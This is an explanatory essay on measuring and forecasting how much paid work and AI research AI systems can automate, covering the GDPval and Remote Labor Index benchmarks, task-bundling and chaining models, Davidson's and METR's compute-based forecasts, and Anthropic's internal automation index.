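Two tests from 2025 try to measure paid work directly, and their results look almost contradictory. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wage bills, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 assignments based on their own work. In one example, summarised by Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list. The average assignment takes an expert seven hours.

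OpenAI based its main scores on 220 of the assignments, five from each occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison usually took them more than an hour. They could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include a GDPval score.

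GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons it won or tied, not the share of anybody's job it can do. Because ties count, two equally good experts would each score above 50% against the other if any of their comparisons ended in a tie. The score also depends partly on graders' taste, since they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. And it doesn't show whether the model's losing work was slightly clumsy or disastrous, which matters a great deal to an employer.

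The score is more useful for estimating how much time an expert could save. Suppose she reviews the model's work for an hour and, if it isn't good enough, does the seven-hour assignment herself. If the GDPval score were the chance that the work is good enough, she would spend an average of 4.7 hours per assignment with Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.1 hours with GPT-5.5. Patwardhan and colleagues examined similar arrangements and found that they could save time and money. But in all of these calculations, the expert still has to review every assignment.

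GDPval also leaves out parts of the jobs it covers. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital, so up to 40% of the work could fall outside the test. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical tasks, communication between people, proprietary software and anything that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge. They also put all the necessary context into the request, whereas in an office somebody has to find out what the client wants and which spreadsheet is current. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

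### The Remote Labor Index: complete projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that clients had already commissioned. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of its samples from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's delivered work. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They took people an average of 29 hours, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200.

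Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept each AI submission as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, much more often than GDPval's graders did, probably because most early submissions were plainly unusable.

The best system in the original study, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six paid less than average, so Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. Across all the systems, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the submissions they analysed and missing parts in 36%. Some videos were eight seconds long when the client had ordered eight minutes.

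The July 2026 results, which predate Astra, were much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished.

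Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. At first the systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out. But more time and software can't explain all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, but scored only 3.75% on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 then scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of agent software, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50.

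The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The testers calibrated the judge on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows why judging is hard. A client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen, which anyone looking only at the picture would have missed.

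### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 took both tests and scored 84.9% on one and 6.3% on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A separate assignment | A complete freelance project |
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them used for the main scores | 240 projects |
| Source | Professionals wrote tasks based on their work | Mostly past commissions |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
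| Grading | Blind comparison with an expert's work | Would a client accept it as at least as good as the professional's? |
| Best score in the original study | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best 2026 score reported here | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

Later evidence suggests that the length of the projects does not explain the lower scores, though Brand and Burnham give it as one reason. In July the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates did not fall on projects that had taken a person longer. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon, which works reasonably well for software, therefore fits this collection of work poorly. So few submissions succeed that the pattern is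 uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that shorter projects would bring GPT-5.5 anywhere near 85%.

The type of output probably matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and their outputs are usually text or Office files. Mazeika and colleagues limited the Remote Labor Index to work that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer. This excluded some of the work that AI does best, such as back-end software development, and left a great deal of design, video and audio. Fable 5's 15.8% is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work it could do, and a sample with more programming would presumably have given a higher figure.

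Complete projects also give a system more ways to fail. A client who orders several views of a house needs the same house in all of them, and some systems changed its appearance from one view to the next. One bad file can make the whole delivery unacceptable, much as one failed step ruins the 20-step project.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* offers another explanation, which is that real freelance briefs are underspecified whereas GDPval's instructions are detailed. This is less convincing because Mazeika and colleagues checked that every brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project. Brand and Burnham likewise describe both tests as giving the system just what it needs.

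A third test, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take an expert only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant documents may explain some of that gap, but it is hard to say how much because the test's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

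GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test a single request followed by a single delivery, which is only part of a job. A freelancer also has to win clients, agree on the brief and make changes when a client dislikes the first version, and an employee has to handle several projects at once while following company policy. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these tests would mainly show that workers could delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

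### When people can take over the weak steps

Whether a jagged system replaces workers or makes them more productive depends partly on how easily an employer can divide up the work. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, sets this out with a version of what economists call the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the performance on every step, so a single bad step drags down everything else. If aᵢ is the AI's performance on step *i* and hᵢ is the person's, an employer who can assign each step separately gets

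output = max(a₁, h₁) × max(a₂, h₂) × … × max(aₙ, hₙ)

A person then does the steps the AI does poorly, so its weaknesses do no harm. The employer benefits from all of the AI's strengths long before its weakest abilities reach human level.

Coey also considers messy jobs, which the employer can only divide into bundles of steps. To take a small example, suppose a job has four steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time. The AI gets three of them right 99% of the time and the last one 30% of the time. The best result the employer can achieve depends on the bundles:

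| How the work divides | Best arrangement | Chance that all four steps go right |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate steps | AI does three, the person does the last | 87% |
| Two bundles of two steps | AI does one bundle, the person does the other | 79% |
| One bundle of four steps | The person does everything | 66% |

The AI is the same in all three rows. In the last row it is useless to the employer, even though it beats the person on three of the four steps. A profile of its abilities would not show this, because the job is what changes between rows.

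Employers can also change how they divide a job into tasks. Coey notes that existing jobs took shape before AI, and that as long as AI has serious weaknesses, it may be very profitable to separate the steps it does well from the ones it does badly. Employers could use AI to decide which steps to send to a person, but the system would have to identify its own weaknesses. The chess apps described by Mineault and colleagues suggest that models often can't do this.

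### Why AI may get a step that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why people may not keep all the work they do better than AI. The paper models work as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. Another option is a chain, in which AI does several steps in a row, passing its output from one to the next, and a person checks only the end result.

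In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She might define the question and give the presentation herself, and let AI do the three steps in between. She would then check the report, but not the data or the analysis separately.

A chain of AI steps needs only one check, so it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a report takes three steps, and the first and last would each take a person hours by hand. The AI gets each of those two right 95% of the time and the middle one 80% of the time. A person can do the middle step in 10 minutes. She needs 15 minutes to check the AI's work, whether it covers one step or three, and if she finds a fault, the AI tries again. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that she catches every fault and that the AI's running time can be ignored.

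Considered alone, the middle step should go to the person. She needs 10 minutes for it, whereas checking the AI's attempts would take her an average of 15 / 0.80, or about 19 minutes. As part of the sequence, however, the step should go to the AI:

- If the AI does all three steps, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.72. She spends an average of 15 / 0.72 ≈ 21 minutes on checking.
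- If she does the middle step, she has to check the AI's work before it and again after it. This takes her 15 / 0.95 + 10 + 15 / 0.95 ≈ 42 minutes.

Letting the AI do the step she is better at halves her time. She should do that step herself only if the AI's success rate on it drops below about 40%. At 20%, the rate on the weak step in the 20-step project, the full chain would take her 83 minutes, so she should do the step herself.

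Handing work from one person to another also takes time, which Demirer and colleagues count separately. Dividing a process among specialists requires repeated handoffs, so once AI can do a long enough chain of steps, a firm may prefer to have one person, possibly with less training, oversee the whole chain.

This argument makes the questionable assumption that a longer chain takes no longer to check. A report based on the wrong data can look perfectly good, just as GPT-5.5's bathroom picture did, so a careful reader would want to check the data too. In the example above, if checking all three steps took 30 minutes instead of 15, the full chain would also take about 42 minutes and lose its advantage. People are therefore most likely to lose steps they do better than AI in work where the end result reveals any earlier mistake.

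Under the model, the order of the steps also matters. Somebody preparing a lecture does background research, makes slides and thinks up examples one after another, so AI can do these steps as a chain. A tutor does similar things between questions to a student, so AI saves much less time, even if both jobs contain the same share of steps that AI does well.

To test such predictions, Demirer and colleagues combined US government descriptions of occupations, ratings of which tasks AI could help with, and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use AI for. They found that the steps people do with AI tend to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, workers used AI for fewer of those steps when they were more scattered. People were also more likely to use AI for a given kind of step in occupations where they used it for the neighbouring steps.

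This is what the model predicts, but the evidence is indirect. The order of the steps in each occupation came from a GPT model rather than from observing people at work. The usage data show where people use AI but not why, so they can't establish that the reason was to reduce checking. Still, they are a good reason to distrust any forecast that counts the tasks AI can do in an occupation and treats the total as the share of the job that will disappear.

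Chaining can also make jobs change suddenly when AI improves gradually. In the three-step example, raising the AI's success on the middle step from 20% to 39% doesn't change who does each step, but with a little more improvement, the person stops doing the middle one. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that AI's abilities rise steadily across many text-based tasks. Even so, jobs could change in jumps.

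### The dispute over the drop-in remote worker

The case for expecting a drop-in remote worker starts from how much a firm must reorganise to use a jagged system well. It has to find out which steps the system can be trusted with, change how work moves between people and decide who checks what. Many firms will do this slowly or badly. Toner says that when somebody predicts slow adoption for this reason, she often hears the reply that it will be slow only until AI can do everything a human remote worker can. An employer could then give the system an account and a manager, as it would a new hire, and leave the rest of the organisation unchanged. If so, a drop-in worker could spread faster than earlier, less capable systems, even if those systems had a head start of several years.

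Toner expects firms to reorganise around uneven AI first. She thinks organisations that change their processes to suit it will have the advantage, especially new companies with few old habits. She also thinks combinations of people and AI may remain important for a long time.

Toner illustrates the difficulty with a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. This work doesn't require brilliance, but it would be hard to put into a prompt. Toner also suspects that a system built for Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for the next university.

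The economics mostly support Toner. Firms can profit from a jagged system as soon as they can separate out the steps it does well or link them together, whereas a drop-in worker isn't possible until the system's weakest relevant ability is good enough. Coey notes that by the time a very jagged system matches people at its worst, its average performance will be far above theirs. Firms would have had a long time, and a strong incentive, to reorganise before then. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients are already combining freelance tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. This fits Toner's expectation, but OpenAI sells the technology, and freelance postings are weak evidence of how companies organise their permanent staff.

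The opposing case is stronger for jobs that are hard to divide. If the steps AI does well are scattered through the working day, as in tutoring, a firm gains little by reorganising around them and may leave the job as it is. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI might instead take over the whole job of tutoring once it can handle every part of a lesson. Tutoring would then go from using little AI to being done almost entirely by AI, without a long period of reorganisation first. The same might happen with Georgetown's finances.

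Freelance commissions are another likely exception, because clients have already defined the work so that an outsider can do it. A client who buys a logo doesn't have to reorganise anything to buy it from an AI. Fable 5 still fails about five projects in six on the Remote Labor Index, but where it succeeds, it can replace the freelancer immediately. The first drop-in AI workers may therefore be freelancers for certain kinds of project, years before any system could take over a post like the one at Georgetown.

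Reorganisation also makes the milestone harder to date. Suppose AI takes over the middle three steps of the data scientist's job, and her employer expects her to handle four times as many business questions. A system that could have done her old job might be unable to do the new one, which consists almost entirely of deciding what to ask, judging reports and persuading colleagues. Someone who tests AI against the 2025 version of the job may declare the milestone reached while employers are still hiring data scientists. Forecasts of a drop-in remote worker should therefore specify the job and the year of its description. A fair trial would put the system in that job for several months, with the same access and supervision as a new employee and no changes to anybody else's work.

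## Forecasting the share of tasks automated

Forecasters can predict a task share, the fraction of a stated set of tasks that AI can do or does, instead of the date when AI will be able to do a whole job. They usually weight tasks by economic value or by the time they take. A firm might find that AI could handle 30% of its working hours one year and 45% the next, without deciding whether either figure amounts to "human level". This measure suits jagged systems because their strengths raise the share immediately, while their weaknesses hold back only the tasks that require the missing abilities.

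### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI being able to readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to take over all of them.

"Readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include everything people could in principle do remotely or that they do with their brains, so they include working out why a pipe leaks but not tightening the joint. Each task counts according to its economic value in 2020. Davidson admits the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already have transformed the economy.

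Davidson then linked each share to an amount of effective compute, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with half the computation, each unit of computation counts double. His best guess was that training AI able to do 20% of the tasks would take 10³² arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and training AI able to do 100% would take 10³⁶. That is a 10,000-fold gap, but he considered any gap from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

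This gap is in effect an estimate of jaggedness, since it would be small if AI mastered all the tasks at about the same time. Davidson's evidence for its size points in different directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. He guessed that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold.
- Among people, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating from this gives a gap of roughly 100-fold. But the calculation treats intelligence as a single quantity, and Davidson notes that AI may be much better at some tasks than at others.
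- Partly automating a job is awkward, so AI that can usefully take over a fifth of the work may already be close to taking over all of it. This suggests a smaller gap.
- The hardest tasks may require training in which a model works on each example for months instead of seconds. The gap would then be more than 100,000-fold.

How long it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson first assumed that people would invest more in chips, software and training runs without help from AI. He then let AI take over part of the research on software and chips, so that each advance sped up the next. He ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs.

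| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, rough estimate | 8 |
| Human investment only, full model | 12 |
| With AI automating some of the research | 5 |
| Median of the simulations | 3 |

The simulations gave a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years, assuming full automation happens by 2100.

More jagged progress could make the transition longer but bring full automation sooner. If the 100% level stays at 10³⁶ operations, a wider gap means that AI able to do 20% of the tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

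A later update by another author changed two of Davidson's inputs. It raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. At the higher rate, the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation takes 3.7 years to cross even if AI gives no help. The update also cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 10³² operations, on the grounds that AI could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. Davidson had expected 10³² operations to automate only 20% of tasks. These changes moved the forecast for full automation from a median of 2043 to around 2030. The cut in the compute requirement was as large as the gap itself, which shows how little anyone knew about the compute needed for a given share.

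### What a share does to the speed of work

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI takes over a share *f* of the work. If the automated tasks then take no time and the rest take as long as before, 100 × (1 − f) hours remain. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Automating 50% of the work makes the project twice as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The last few per cent matter most. Going from 98% to 99% saves only one hour of a 100-hour project, but it doubles the speed, as does going from zero to 50%, which saves 50 hours.

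The share in the formula is a share of working time, not of tasks. If AI does nine one-hour tasks and leaves people one that takes 11 hours, it has automated 90% of the tasks but only 45% of the work, and the speed-up is 1.8 instead of 10. Automated tasks also take some time. If AI works only 10 times as fast as people, automating 99% of a project makes it about nine times as fast, rather than 100 times.

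Anthropic has seen this law's effect in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became the bottleneck.

For a whole organisation, the same formula gives the increase in output, as long as people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. The formula also assumes that the work needs every task in fixed proportions, but people can often do more of one task to make up for less of another. A researcher with unlimited coding help might test 50 ideas instead of thinking hard about which five are best.

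Economists call this substitution, and Davidson includes it in his model. If AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people divide their time among the rest, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how well tasks can replace one another. If they can't do so at all, ρ is minus infinity, the exponent is 1 and the result is Amdahl's law. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

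| Share automated | No substitution | Davidson's best guess, with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The largest figures are mathematical limits, not forecasts. Davidson's full model also includes machines and, for software research, the computers that run experiments, which AI can't replace with more cognitive work. He made a "wild guess" that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP about sixfold with no additional capital.

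Amdahl's law also explains why AI's help shortens his transition so much. Let *x* be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that without AI's help *x* would fall from 1 to 0 at a steady rate in one unit of time. Falling from 0.8 to 0 would take 0.8 units. With AI's help, progress is 1/*x* times as fast, so the time is the integral of *x* from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.8² / 2 = 0.32. The transition is therefore 2.5 times as fast, close to the drop from 12 years to 5 in his full model.

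### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa applied the same approach to AI research and development in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. He simplified the AI Futures Model, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, from 33 parameters to eight.

His first equation gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

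C is the amount of compute and S is the efficiency of the software, so C × S is effective compute. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation increases with further gains in effective compute. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve that rises towards 100% but never reaches it.

The second equation gives the rate at which software improves:

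dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labour available for each of those tasks, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from more labour and more compute, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Better software raises effective compute, which raises the share of tasks automated and so speeds up software research.

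| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower |
| Growth of human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
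| Growing difficulty of software gains (β) | 0.3 to 1 |

Kwa describes these inputs as "basically educated guesses". They give a median date of mid or late 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 99% takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 1,000 times as much at the fast end of the range for 1/v and 240 million times at the slow end. At the start of 2026, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year on METR's figures (5 × 2.6). At that rate, the increase would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 at the slow end, which gives dates from 2028 to 2033. The actual simulations are more complex than this calculation because they also let AI speed up research and let the growth of compute slow down.

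The curve also limits which milestones a forecaster can date. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as long as going from 50% to 90%, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as long again. The curve never reaches 100%, so the model can't give a date for it.

Automating 99% of the tasks has a smaller effect on research in this model than Amdahl's law suggests. The labour available for each remaining task rises 100-fold, but research output rises only by a factor of 100^α. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the factor is between 1.6 and 5. He finds that growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour, even when the labour includes people freed from automated tasks.

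Several of Kwa's assumptions make his forecast of automation later. He allowed no substitution between tasks, whereas the AI Futures Model sets the substitution parameter ρ at about −2, which would raise the gain in effective labour at 99% automation from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. He also left out full automation and any acceleration in AI's progress beyond what the equations produce. His assumption that enough compute could always make up for a shortage of labour makes the forecast earlier. He also treated programming and research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, as a single skill, and did not model AI's effects on the wider economy.

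He spent about 15 hours on this and puts little weight on the exact date, but he argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In his model, a later date requires both very slow automation and software that quickly becomes harder to improve. But he got this result by changing the inputs while keeping the S-shaped curve. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

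### How the list of tasks changes the share

A share means little without the list of tasks behind it. Epoch AI wanted to know how much of the US economy AI could affect without robots, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every task in the government's O*NET database as remote or not. It labelled 34% of the tasks as remote. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| What is counted | Share that is remote |
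|---|---|
| Tasks | 34% |
| Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% |
| Occupations whose three most important tasks are all remote | 18% |
| Jobs, in an earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman | 37% |
| Wages, in the same study | 46% |

Dingel and Neiman used the same database, but a different method, to estimate which jobs people could do from home in a pandemic. They looked at survey answers about working conditions, such as whether people worked outdoors every day. Epoch suspects that the pandemic lowered the standard for counting a job as doable from home. For example, a doctor could see patients by video, although the care might be worse.

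If AI did all the remote tasks and nothing else, it would do 34% of all tasks and 100% of remote tasks. Davidson's definition would give a third figure, because he also counts the thinking a plumber does on site.

The economic gain depends on how easily remote work can replace other work, as well as on the share of tasks automated. In Epoch's pessimistic scenario, remote work is a poor substitute for other work, and US GDP roughly doubles once AI automates remote work. In its optimistic scenario, the two kinds of work replace each other easily, and GDP grows more than tenfold. Epoch counts 34% of tasks as 34% of work in both scenarios, which is right only if the average remote task accounts for as much work as the average of the other tasks.

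Epoch favours the optimistic scenario, partly because US GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers moved to remote work. This could mean that remote work is a good substitute for work in person. But as Epoch acknowledges, it could also mean that far more than 34% of tasks were remote all along, so the small fall in GDP doesn't show how large the share of remote tasks is.

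The government's list is also too coarse for following AI research. One of its tasks for computer scientists is analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

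Epoch divided a task further if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that need research taste more finely, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. These divisions make the list more informative, but they also affect the share of tasks automated if every task counts equally. Suppose AI can do 30 of 60 tasks, and someone splits five of the other 30 into three parts each. The list now has 70 tasks, and the share falls from 50% to 43% even though AI can do the same work as before. Weighting each task by the time it takes would avoid this.

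New tasks cause a different problem. Suppose AI takes over 80 hours of a 100-hour project, but people then spend 20 extra hours checking its work. People still work 40 hours, so the gain is 2.5-fold, not the fivefold gain suggested by AI's 80% share of the original work. Tasks can also disappear. Epoch points out that AI researchers might not need to write memos for one another.

Davidson keeps the total from changing by using the tasks and values of 2020. But a fixed list becomes outdated. Someone using a list from 1700, when most people worked on farms, would conclude that machines have already automated most human work. Updating the values can instead understate automation, because automated work often becomes cheap. Agriculture now accounts for only 1% to 2% of US GDP, so automating it completely would barely change a share based on today's values.

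### Who rates the tasks

Epoch's list comes with a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Anthropic used this scale in September 2026 for an index of its own research, announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

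Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The automated share is therefore zero, 26% or more than 90%, depending on which level counts as automation. If these were shares of working time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1, 1.35 or more than 10 times. These figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic works, because people still spend time directing and supervising Claude.

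Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The company has an interest in how capable Claude appears, and the models' ratings might reflect the company's blind spots about what counts as leading. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators monitor such figures, which would help if they also rated a sample of the work themselves.

METR's model assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, while Anthropic's figure for a month later was less than 1%. The two figures are compatible because Kwa chose his range to match a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times, which researchers can get from an assistant that never leads a task.

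The rise in Anthropic's index is also much faster than METR's curve implies. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a share of 1% would reach only about 2% in six months, even at the fast end of Kwa's range. Claude may have improved unusually quickly, but the boundary between levels could also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them from "collaborates" to "leads".

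### What AI can do and what it does

"AI can do 20% of tasks" may mean that one copy of a system performs them well enough, that there are enough computers to run copies in place of everyone who does those tasks, or that employers have handed the work over. Davidson's forecast requires the first two conditions but not the third, so it leaves out delays in adoption. He expected these delays to slow AI's economic effects more than its effects on AI research, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to persuade.

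A record of what people use AI for doesn't show how much of the work AI can do. Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, therefore weights the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them.

For AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several of them would show what has changed in practice:

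- how researchers divide their working time, recorded by software;
- how much of the research budget goes on compute;
- how many researchers a company employs, and how senior they are;
- how well people, AI and mixed teams do on the same research tasks;
- which actions AI may take without a person's approval.

Of these measures, working time is closest to the quantity in Amdahl's law, since it shows which tasks people still do. But total hours may not fall, because researchers can use the time they save to start more projects. Spending on compute could rise because chips became more expensive, even if AI did no more of the work. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures.

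Another approach is to measure the pace of research and work backwards to the share of tasks automated. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the acceleration came from AI. It also warned that progress on less clearly defined tasks might not have accelerated as much.

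Even if AI had caused the whole acceleration, the share of tasks automated couldn't be inferred from the doubling alone. Under Amdahl's law, starting from no automation, a doubling requires a share of 50%. In Kwa's model, where extra labour has a weaker effect on research, it requires at least 86%. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

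### One scale of difficulty

Davidson's and METR's models both use a single number, effective compute, to determine what share of tasks AI can do. They rank all tasks from easiest to hardest and assume that AI becomes able to do them in that order. Jaggedness affects only how much more effective compute one task requires than another. The models therefore treat two systems with the same effective compute as having the same strengths, even if one was trained mainly on code and the other on medical images.

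The ranking also assumes that more compute improves every ability. Suppose that 5% of research tasks need lasting memory, and that AI can't acquire it without a new kind of algorithm. The share of tasks automated would then stop at 95% and the speed-up at 20 times, however large the training runs became. METR's curve would still pass 99%. Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out the supply of training data, which could hold back some abilities more than others. The model also doesn't account for whether AI already does the neighbouring tasks, which can determine whether AI or a person does a given step in a sequence.

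Forecasting a separate share for each kind of work would deal with part of the problem. Suppose researchers spend half of their time programming and half choosing what to investigate, and AI automates 99% of the first half and 40% of the second. AI has then automated 69.5% of the work, and research is 3.3 times as fast. Automating the rest of the programming would barely increase that speed. A forecaster who had watched only the total climb while AI learned to program would expect it to keep climbing, and would be too optimistic. But if AI then quickly learned to choose what to investigate, the total would rise much faster than the earlier trend suggested.

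## Forecasting with milestones, and when a threshold is still useful

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, predicts dates for milestones instead of task shares. The first is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

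### From time horizons to a date

The original AI Futures Model required an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder. Each forecaster guessed what time horizon such a system would have, and the model extended METR's trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach that horizon. It then simulated how quickly developers would reach that amount, allowing for changes in the supply of chips and researchers and for AI's help with the research.

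A simplified version in months shows which guesses matter. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and an automated coder needs 2,048 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to double 11 times, which takes 44 months at four months per doubling. If an automated coder needs three working years instead, the date moves back by only about six months. But the result changes a lot if the doublings themselves speed up or slow down:

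| Time taken by each doubling | Months to reach a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 27 |
| Always four months | 44 |
| 10% more than the one before | 74 |

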